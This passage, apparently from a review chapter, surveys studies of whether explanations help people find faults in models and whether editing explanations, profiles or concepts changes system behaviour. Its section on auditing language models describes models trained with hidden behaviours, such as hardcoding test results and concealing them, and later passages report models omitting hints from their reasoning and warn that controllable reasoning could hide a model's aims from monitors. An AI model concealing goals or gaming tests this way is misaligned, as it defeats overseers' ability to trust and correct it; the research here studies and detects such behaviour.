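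The number of people who reject a faulty model after seeing its explanations means little without a control group that sees no explanations and a count of how many people wrongly reject a sound model. Suppose 70 out of 100 people reject the faulty model after seeing its explanations. If 65 out of 100 people who saw only its predictions also reject it, the explanations contributed very little. If 60 out of 100 people reject a sound model after seeing its explanations, the explanations have mostly made people suspicious.

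### The founding tests

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. Participants saw photos, the model's predictions and heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to the model. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

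The study used three kinds of heatmap. The simplest, Gradient, colours each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the output. SmoothGrad averages these values over several noisy copies of the photo, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a baseline image to the photo.

One model was sound, and another relied on the background of the photos. The other faults were wrong labels in the training data, accidentally reset weights, and breeds the model had never learned.

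The researchers also checked by computer that heatmaps can reveal a model's reliance on backgrounds. They trained a model on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It could then tell empty sky from empty forest with 97% accuracy, and its heatmaps emphasised the background.

People made only limited use of this kind of evidence. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 with Gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most participants said the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Participants could have seen those errors without a heatmap, but the study had no group without explanations to test this.

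Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added this control group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and left the others to find the problem themselves.

Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, they tested two kinds of explanation. TCAV scores how strongly a prediction depends on a concept someone named, such as stripes. The other shows the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

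| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 (approval) to 3 (indecision). Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three was effective. This is a little too harsh on heatmaps and concept scores, which gave people some ability to tell the models apart, since the sound model's rating stayed at 4. Influential examples lowered both models' ratings equally. However, one-point differences between medians are a crude measure. Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the faulty model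 was even rated higher than the sound one.

### Why an unsuspected fault is harder to find

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. If she suspected the tag, she could choose an X-ray that has one and check whether the heatmap highlights it. Otherwise, she may look only at X-rays without tags, whose heatmaps can't show her that the model relies on the tag.

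The other methods have the same weakness. TCAV can test for the tag only if she names it as a concept. Its scores for ordinary clinical concepts did not reliably distinguish the faulty model from a sound one. She could find the tag through influential training examples only if she started from an X-ray that contains it.

Even a highlighted tag could mislead a user, because the heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the model was ignoring. To measure these false alarms by computer, the researchers used models that they had confirmed to be sound, meaning that adding a tag to an image switched the prediction to the tag's class less than 10% of the time. They compared these models' heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.41 to 0.63 for X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score far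 below 0.1.

Some faults are hard to find even for someone who suspects them. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, neither heatmaps nor concept scores revealed it reliably.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown faults, and argues that some may be effective. But such a score can show only that an explanation contains the relevant information, not that people will act on it. In the 2020 study, most participants noticed that the heatmaps looked wrong but still did not firmly reject the model.

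### Judging predictions without expertise

Participants in the dog study could often ignore the explanations because they could judge the predictions themselves. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, avoided this problem by using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Their 98 English-speaking participants judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong. Each prediction came with three training examples of the digit the model had predicted.

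A conventional system chooses the examples that most resemble the new image. This can hide an error, because if the model misclassifies an oddly written 4 as a 5, the nearest examples will be the 5s that look most like that 4. Feature-guided selection instead picks typical 5s, giving priority to the parts of the image that matter most for recognising a 5, so the mismatch is easier to see.

People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the predictions correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% for the conventional method. They also took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. Their judgments improved because they rated the wrong predictions as less plausible. Their ratings of correct predictions hardly changed, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every prediction.

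The gain is modest, and the study again had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that either of the two kinds of example is better than none. It also tested a different skill from finding a fault in the model, since someone can see that a digit isn't a 5 without learning why the model classified it as one.

### Whether the order of examples biases people

People who debug a model usually review many explanations in a row, and the early ones might affect how they judge later ones. In a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system perform well at first relied on it too much afterwards. If the same happened during debugging, people might overlook faults that appear late.

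*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photos of people, each with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could control when the errors appeared.

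In the first experiment, everyone reviewed the same 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were right. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The order made almost no difference to participants' final boxes, which covered an average of about 76% of the face in the rising and falling groups and 75% in the constant one. Participants who saw most of the errors early were slightly less inclined to accept wrong boxes on difficult images. In the second experiment, a pretend update separated two sessions, and final boxes covered an average of 78% of the face in all three groups.

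These results suggest that order is a minor problem, at least in short sessions. Participants also corrected explanations fairly well, but their task was much easier than finding an unknown fault. They knew that a good box surrounds a face, so they only had to check each box against that standard. Even so, they covered only 69% of the face when the box was wrong, compared with 80% when it was right. On difficult images they often raised a kind of false alarm by moving boxes that were already correct.

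### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People who misunderstand what an explanation covers can also see faults that the model doesn't have. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One kind of explanation showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score. Another, a what-if curve, showed how the score would change if only one fact changed.

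Participants read the displayed information well but rarely noticed when it was not enough to answer a question. All nine used the curves to rank the facts by their importance to the current score. One reasoned that the fact with the steepest curve must have mattered most. But a steep curve shows how the score would change if the fact changed, and does not measure how much the fact's present value contributed.

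Such inferences could easily mislead someone debugging a model. Suppose an explanation shows that an applicant's number of loans lowered the score. A reader might infer that taking out more loans would raise the score, decide that this is absurd, and report a fault. The explanation doesn't support that inference, and the model may contain no such rule.

More explanations did not reliably help the interviewees, because they tended to interpret the new ones in light of what they already believed. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who used it while studying two applicants and then answered questions about two others without it. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions for which people correctly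 chose "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Support during practice | Contributions to the score | What-if curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provides a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not just learned to say "cannot tell" more often. Their accuracy on such questions about contributions to the score rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, so extra practice may account for some of the gain. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The study included no planted faults, so it can't show how many false reports such misreadings would cause.

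### Auditors of language models

Faults are harder to find in language models because they may appear only in certain conversations. Researchers test for such faults in auditing games, where auditors search for a behaviour that someone else has planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated auditor instead.

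Researchers trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to disclose it. Some models favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, while others passed off hardcoded test results as solutions to impossible programming problems. Another language model, acting as the auditor, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

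With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but lowered the rate by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against disclosure. The most successful tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. It raised the overall success rate to 58.0% without examining the target's internal activity.

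Useful evidence often did not lead the auditor to the fault. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. In a model that hardcoded test results, it picked out features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The tool helped much more with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The auditor identified that bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool, compared with 1 without it. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have. The auditor pursued these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

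Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a natural fault could be more diffuse. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, they asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled the model, which got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after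 the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change such behaviours. They gave it either the conversation alone or the conversation plus output from one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, although the researchers had chosen them because they had worked in earlier auditing games. The tools usually detected both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but their output almost never stated that one caused the other. One tool's output did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

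The readers here were AI models rather than people, and they predicted the effects of edits rather than looking for faults. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that success at finding planted faults will carry over to natural ones.

### Whether the failures condemn the criterion

Defenders of the debugging view can reply that these tests count against particular kinds of explanation, above all heatmaps, and not against the idea that an explanation should help people find faults. Some heatmaps certainly don't help. When Adebayo and colleagues reset the upper layers of a network in 2020, several methods produced almost the same heatmap as before, so nobody could have found the damage by studying it.

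In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This standard would exclude many of these methods. Citing earlier critics, they note that heatmaps often help researchers form intuitions without producing a claim that a test could refute. "The model uses the hospital tag" is a better claim because anyone can remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

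Other kinds of explanation have done better. People who saw the word lists in EluciDebug, the email program from the 2015 experiment, learned that it relied on irrelevant words, which people without explanations had not suspected. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) replaces heatmaps with pairs of pictures. Its method changes one feature of a photo at a time and looks for changes that reverse the classifier's decision. The pairs showed that a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars relied on rail tracks, which previous work had not reported.

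Users of such a method don't need to suspect the tracks in advance, which addresses the main weakness the 2022 study identified. They still have to recognise that tracks are irrelevant to the type of car. This is easy with trains but would be much harder with an unfamiliar medical scan.

The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the criterion, which planted-fault tests themselves depend on to separate good explanations from bad ones. It is a weaker defence of reading explanations to find faults. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested were not heatmaps, and they didn't help either. A series of experiments exposed the problem with the parameter names. An AI agent edited the prompt and counted how often the error returned, and a complete investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars.

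Alice could run a simpler experiment of the same kind by deleting a word from a message. She would learn whether the deletion changes her mail program's output for that message, even if the program's own explanation were misleading.

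## Whether editing an explanation changes what the system does

When Alice deletes a word from a message, she changes the input but not the program or its explanation. She can run a similar experiment to test what happens when she edits the explanation. Before she raises the slider for "hockey", she uses the word list to predict the result and writes down her predictions. Bob's message should move to "sports", and messages that don't mention hockey should stay in their folders. She then raises the slider, runs the program again and compares the result with her predictions.

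Without the prediction, the test would be weak, because a slider that shuffled Alice's mail at random would pass if she only checked whether something changed. With the prediction, an edit that has no effect can also pass. If the list shows that "monday" has no influence, removing it should change nothing.

She should note what ought to stay the same, because edits have side effects. In a version of her program that used only four words, raising the slider for "hockey" also moved a message about a "team" out of the sports folder, which she could not have predicted from the slider. Some systems' output also varies from run to run, so an evaluator needs to know how much it varies without any edit.

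### Changing a concept and recomputing the answer

An edit affects the output most directly in a concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The model's first stage takes an input, such as a photograph, and estimates whether each of several human-named concepts is present. The second stage computes the answer from the concept values alone.

If x is the photograph, g the first stage and f the second, the answer is f(g(x)). In a concept intervention, a person replaces one or more of the values g produced, and f recomputes the answer from the edited values.

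Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a concept bottleneck model to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six concepts. The example below uses three of those concepts, with invented weights. A positive weight counts towards Savannah and a negative one towards Le Conte's. The model's first stage has missed the stripes on a Savannah sparrow's chest, and the user corrects it by marking them as present.

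| Concept | Weight | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| White throat | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total score** | | −1 | +1 |
| **Probability of Savannah** | | 27% | 73% |

The second stage multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A user who can see the weights can work out the new answer before making the edit, but with only the list of concepts they have to guess how much the stripes matter.

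The edit changes one output but not the model, so the first stage may miss the stripes on the next bird too.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes another kind of intervention, which changes the input image. If a detector reports dots on unmarked skin, a user can set the value of "dots" to 0. If it misses dots, the user can enhance them in the image until the detector picks them up. Changing the image tests both stages, whereas changing the value tests only the second.

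Researchers usually test interventions automatically, by taking the correct concepts from an annotated dataset. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports such a test on two collections of photographs, ImageNet (objects and animals) and CUB (birds). It counts the answers that the edits made wrong as well as the ones they corrected.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of wrong answers fixed | Share of right answers spoiled |
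|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| CUB | 76.5% | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% |

The last column understates the damage, because the model started with many more right answers than wrong ones. For every 100 bird photographs, the edits corrected about 14 wrong answers and made about 8 right answers wrong. The paper also reports a control that scrambled the match between concept names and the values they change, and concludes that the benefit depends on the names being attached to the right values.

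*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a two-stage design that writes a caption for an image and then classifies the caption. Adding one concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on images from the classes the model most often got wrong (from 60.6% to 72.8% for photographs of flowers). However, the test took the concept from the correct class, so the edit partly gave away the answer, which a user who needs the model wouldn't already know.

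### When a concept value carries extra information

Putting in correct concepts can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. One cause is leakage, in which a concept value carries information unrelated to the concept.

Leakage is possible because concept values are often numbers between 0 and 1. A user reads any value above 0.5 as "present", but the second stage can treat 0.6 and 0.9 differently. Suppose researchers train both stages together on photographs in which Savannah sparrows usually stand on sand and Le Conte's sparrows in grass. The first stage may learn to give "striped chest" a value of about 0.6 for a striped bird on sand and about 0.9 for one in grass. The second stage then learns to classify values from 0.5 to 0.75 as Savannah and higher values as Le Conte's.

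A model correctly identifies a Savannah sparrow on a beach and gives "striped chest" a value of 0.6. The user sees that the chest is definitely striped and changes the value to 1. The model then switches its answer to Le Conte's sparrow. The edit was accurate, but it made the answer wrong because the original value also carried information about the sand, which the edit erased.

Measuring how accurately the model detects concepts won't reveal this, because 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "present" and the first stage is scored as correct either way. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only two concepts were whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and the images contained neither digit. The concepts should have been useless, but the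 model still did clearly better than guessing.

Developers can reduce leakage by training the second stage on the correct concept labels instead of the first stage's estimates, so that it never learns to use a hidden signal. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 also helps. Bogani and colleagues trained their two stages separately and used yes-or-no concepts. Reducing leakage can lower accuracy. If six concepts aren't enough to tell two species apart, a model whose concept values also carry information about the background will make better predictions than one whose values don't, at least on photographs like those in its training data.

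A dataset's labels can also be wrong for a particular image. Bogani and colleagues point out that CUB assigns concepts to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind may still have the label "striped breast". An automatic test that inserts this label adds a concept that isn't visible in the photograph. The label may also reveal the correct species, since birds of the same species share the same labels. Bogani and colleagues therefore chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

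### When people make the edits

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the automatic corrections with ones made by real users in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70% of these images. In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some people had an accurate model, which chose the best move in 98.9% of test cases, and others had a weaker one, which did so in 81.3%.

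Participants who could edit the concepts did so with sliders from 0 to 1, and the model updated its answer at once.

| | Skin images | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who edited, out of those who could | 7 of 12 | 23 of 52 |
| Edits | 93 | 243 |
| Edits that switched a concept between present and absent | 44 | 152 |
| Edits that changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Most edits did not change the system's answer, including most of those that switched a concept on or off. At least 30 of the 44 switches in the skin study and at least 123 of the 152 in the Blackjack study left the answer unchanged. These minimums assume that every change of answer came from a switch.

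Furby and colleagues classified about half of the edits in the skin study and two-thirds of those in the Blackjack study as adjustments rather than corrections, meaning that people were unsure of a concept or were exploring how the model would react. The corrections were also disappointing, because in most cases people's edits made the concept values more accurate while the model's answers stayed about as accurate as before or got worse. The exception was the weaker Blackjack model, whose answers improved or stayed about as accurate.

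Furby and colleagues think the models relied on different concepts from the ones people considered important. For example, a dermatologist might correct "scale" and see no change because the model's answer depends on other concepts. That would be fair if the explanation had shown that "scale" had little weight. But a bare list of concepts doesn't show weights, so users have to discover them by moving the sliders. The skin study included only 12 experts, too few to establish how common the problem is.

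Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies with 705 people, about a quarter of whom could edit the model's concepts. One study used the sparrows, which were unfamiliar to most people but had visible markings. The other asked people to spot fraudulent emails using concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", which are more a matter of opinion. The accuracy figures here are for participants' final answers, not the model's.

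| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept values that people edited | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that people edited | 9% | 5% |
| People's accuracy on items where they made an edit | 82% | 88% |
| People's accuracy on items where they made none | 83% | 79% |
| People who never edited anything | 36% | 35% |

People mostly edited the right things, but they left most of the wrong values unchanged. Their edits were associated with better answers only for the sparrows. Participants chose when to edit, so more motivated people may have both edited more and answered better. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding people who never edited improved the results for sparrows but not for emails. An edit to a visible stripe has a clear right answer, but two careful readers can disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", and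 the model may have learned yet another meaning.

### Profiles that a person can rewrite

A recommender with an editable text profile must also interpret what the person wrote. Radlinski and colleagues proposed such profiles partly because people can write anything in them, but that freedom makes the effect of an edit hard to predict.

*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) describes LACE, a program that recommends scientific papers. LACE infers a user's interests from the papers they have saved and lists them as short topics, such as "sentiment analysis". The user can ask for papers on a topic, exclude it, or change its wording.

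To test the first two controls, Mysore and colleagues simulated 280 choices, pairing each of 14 common topics with 20 users. They scored how well the top 20 recommendations covered the chosen topic. The score was 36.7 before the choice, 49.8 if the simulated user asked for the topic, and 25.9 if the user excluded it. They also replaced topics with close equivalents, such as "document retrieval" for "passage retrieval". These replacements should change very little, and the program's success at finding papers that users had actually saved stayed at about 42%.

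Twenty computer science researchers then tried to improve their own recommendations, using both LACE and a simpler program that only let them remove papers from the set representing their interests. On a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards placing wanted papers near the top, scores rose from 71.7 to 86.2 with LACE and from 69.2 to 82.0 with the simpler program. The difference between the gains wasn't statistically significant. The simulations show that topic edits change the recommendations, but the user study doesn't show that these edits work better than removing papers.

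Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, let the profile be ordinary prose. A language model writes a summary of about 200 words, and the recommender turns it into a list of numbers. It does the same with the person's past ratings, then mixes the two lists:

Mixture = α × summary + (1 − α) × past ratings

When α is 1, the system uses only the summary, and when it is 0, editing the summary has no effect. Accuracy tended to peak between these values, while the effect of edits kept growing as α rose. A company that set α purely for accuracy would therefore weaken users' control, and users couldn't tell from reading their summaries.

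For the largest edit, a language model rewrote each summary to swap the person's favourite and least favourite film genres. Penaloza and colleagues scored each genre's prominence in the top 20 from 0 to 1. With one version of the system and α at 1, the newly favoured genre gained 0.74 and the rejected one lost 0.47. With another version, which combined the two lists differently and had no training step to align them, the gain was only 0.06 and the loss 0.19, although its summaries would look just as editable to the user.

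Small edits also had some effect. The researchers picked an item ranked between 100th and 500th and replaced one sentence in the summary with a few words about the item's plot or themes. The item typically rose by tens of places, which would often still leave it too low for anyone to see.

### Asking for less

Penaloza and colleagues also replaced the whole summary with a short instruction. Asking for more of a genre worked, but asking for less was much harder, because mentioning the genre at all tended to promote it. They got around this by subtracting the instruction from the person's past ratings instead of adding it, so the system first has to recognise that the request is negative.

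Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, found the same problem in a broader test covering 19 film genres and 75 types of content that some viewers want to avoid, such as a dog dying. For each topic and each of ten users, they added a sentence to the user's profile asking for more or less of that content. They then compared the system's rankings before and after the edit, using 50 films with the content and 50 without it.

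The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the content ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. It is 0.5 if the content makes no difference to the ranking. The table shows the average change for two ways of ranking films.

| Ranking method | After asking for more | After asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Similarity between the profile and the film's description | +0.064 | +0.047 |

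The second method responds better when users ask for more of something, but when they ask for less, the ranking moves in the wrong direction. The method compares texts by how close their meanings are, so a profile that says "The user does not want to see mystery movies" matches the description of a mystery film more closely than a profile that never mentions mysteries. A user who wrote that sentence would get more mysteries, even though the profile correctly says they don't want them.

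The language model moved the ranking in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 topics when asked for more and 76 when asked for less. The changes were small, though, especially for sensitive content. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies lowered the measure by only 0.001. One cause was that the model ranked films from their titles and short descriptions, which often didn't reveal whether a dog died. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to the descriptions, the average effect of asking for less sensitive content grew from −0.017 to −0.172.

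To check for side effects, they also ranked the film each person actually watched next against only those films that the edit should have affected equally. Its rank changed by less than four places out of 50 on average, so the edits mostly preserved the system's existing model of the person's taste.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the researchers behind TEARS, describes a system that writes profiles from the content itself, such as film trailers, product photographs or music. In each test, a language model adds one attribute to a profile or removes one from it, and the researchers count how many of the top 20 recommendations have that attribute before and after the edit. Recommendations moved further in the intended direction than with TEARS, for both additions and removals. Effects varied by genre, and drama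 was relatively hard to add or remove because about half of the films in the catalogue count as dramas and many also belong to other genres.

Removing a mention of horror from a profile is different from stating a dislike of it. When the researchers changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", a system trained only on descriptions of what people liked did not respond consistently, but one trained on summaries of both likes and dislikes recommended less of the rejected genre. Designers can make a system respond to stated dislikes by including them in its training, but users can't tell from a profile whether they have done so.

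Öncel and colleagues had two language models check the edits to clothing profiles, and found that more than 98% preserved the information that was not supposed to change. This shows that the edited profiles were suitable for the test, but not that the other recommendations stayed the same. Their main score measures only the attribute the edit targeted, so a system that added horror films by discarding everything else the person liked could still score well.

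### Buttons on large platforms

Researchers can run these tests on their own systems as often as they like, but outsiders studying a commercial platform usually have to observe real users. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) studied YouTube this way with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that let them reject recommended videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, each rejection sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

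Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button 12%, and "not interested" 11%. All four had some effect, so none was a placebo. But a person who clicks "not interested" would expect it to prevent more than about one in nine unwanted recommendations. YouTube's own auditors later reported that changing its options affected recommendations, which could be true even if the effects were this small.

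Mozilla's figures are now four years old, and platforms have since introduced controls that show more of what they infer about users. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists a user's interests in words and lets the user add or remove them. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe how the underlying system works and test whether edits change the feed. They work for Meta, which owns Instagram, so the company is evaluating its own product.

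The system infers interests from recent activity and shows the user some of them. It stores the user's additions and removals separately, and later inferences can't override them. When someone adds "painting", the system searches for videos about painting, raises their scores, and can reserve a few top positions for them. The edit changes the recommendations directly, without retraining the recommender. It affects the model only later, through the user's reactions to those recommendations.

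On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. This figure overstates the control's effect because Instagram might have shown them such a video anyway, so Guo and colleagues switched off parts of the system for randomly chosen users.

| Part removed | Fall in new interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for matching videos | 8.7 points |
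| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

The experiment defined a match slightly more narrowly, but it suggests that somewhat under half of new interests would have received a matching video without the edit. The edit accounts for the other 33.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that adding an interest works, although one matching video in a day is an easy standard to meet.

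The evidence for removals is thinner. In a separate experiment, a stronger filter reduced the reappearance of removed interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter. This relative improvement doesn't show how often a topic comes back after the user removes it, which is what matters to someone trying to avoid a subject.

Promoting every video that matches a new interest can fill the feed with one topic, so Guo and colleagues' system tracks how much of each interest a person has recently seen and promotes it less once it has shown enough. A more responsive version of this tracking reduced a measure of this problem by 15.4%. The visible list also doesn't fully explain the feed. Guo and colleagues say that users see a selection of a larger set of interests, and they don't claim to expose everything the recommender has learned.

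### Reasoning, memories and internal features of language models

Language models offer users other things to edit, the most readable being the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. If the answer depends on these steps, changing one should change the answer in a predictable way. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They put a mistake into a model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked its final answer. The answer changed often on some sets of questions and rarely on others. When the answer stays the same, the model may have detected the mistake or may not have needed the reasoning.

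The reasoning can also omit what a user would want to change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A user could not remove a hint's influence by editing reasoning that never mentions it.

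In research on language models, the "controllability" of reasoning can also mean how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. For example, evaluators might tell a model to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A high score on this measure doesn't give users any more control. It may be a bad sign, since a model that can choose what its reasoning reveals could hide its aims from people who monitor it.

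Stored memories are short statements that a user can delete, which makes them look easier to control, but deleting one may not stop the system from using the same fact. An evaluator can check by deleting a memory, starting a new conversation and asking a question whose answer would depend on it. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations as well as its list of saved memories, so a user who deletes "is vegetarian" from the list may still get vegetarian recipes if the same fact appears in an old chat. Balog and colleagues' partially transparent film recommender had the same weakness, because hidden preferences still affected its recommendations.

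Researchers can also edit a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They identified internal features that seemed to represent Texas and replaced them with features for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as their account of the model's reasoning predicted. Their account passes this test particularly clearly because the edit changed the state but left the request for a capital intact.

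Such edits are less dependable as a general control. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of getting two small models to include a chosen concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method of altering internal activity, and methods that used features from sparse autoencoders did poorly. The effect of a change is also hard to predict, and the interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested didn't help.

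## Whether people's corrections make the model better

When a user corrects a concept bottleneck model by marking a sparrow's chest as striped, the correction fixes at most one output. To improve the model, corrections must change how it treats photographs that nobody has corrected, so the test is its accuracy on those.

Users can change a simple model directly, as EluciDebug's users did when they dragged the bar for a word. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and usually no single one represents a concept such as a striped chest. Explanatory interactive learning tries to solve this problem by retraining a model on people's corrections to its explanations as well as to its labels. The model explains a prediction, a person marks what is wrong with the explanation, and training uses the marks to adjust the model.

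Correcting labels alone can't fix a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of returning to hospital. It had learned from the records that asthma lowers the risk, but this pattern existed only because patients with asthma had received better care. Every label was accurate, so the fault was visible only in the model's reasons.

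### Penalising the wrong reasons

In the method that Ross and colleagues propose, a person marks the inputs that should not matter, such as the pixels of a hospital tag. Training then penalises the network for being sensitive to them. The measure of sensitivity is the gradient, which is how steeply the network's output changes when an input changes slightly. Training minimises this total, called the loss:

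Loss = label error + λ₁ × Σ (A × G)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

A is 1 for an input the person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other. G is the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes with respect to that input. The middle sum runs over every input of every training example, and λ₁ sets how much the penalty counts. The last term is standard and keeps the network's weights, θ, small.

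Suppose a model estimates a child's age from two inputs, bone length and a hospital tag. A radiologist marks only the tag, so the mask is (0, 1). The gradients are 0.4 for bone length and 1.5 for the tag, and λ₁ is 10. The penalty is:

10 × [(0 × 0.4)² + (1 × 1.5)²] = 10 × 2.25 = 22.5

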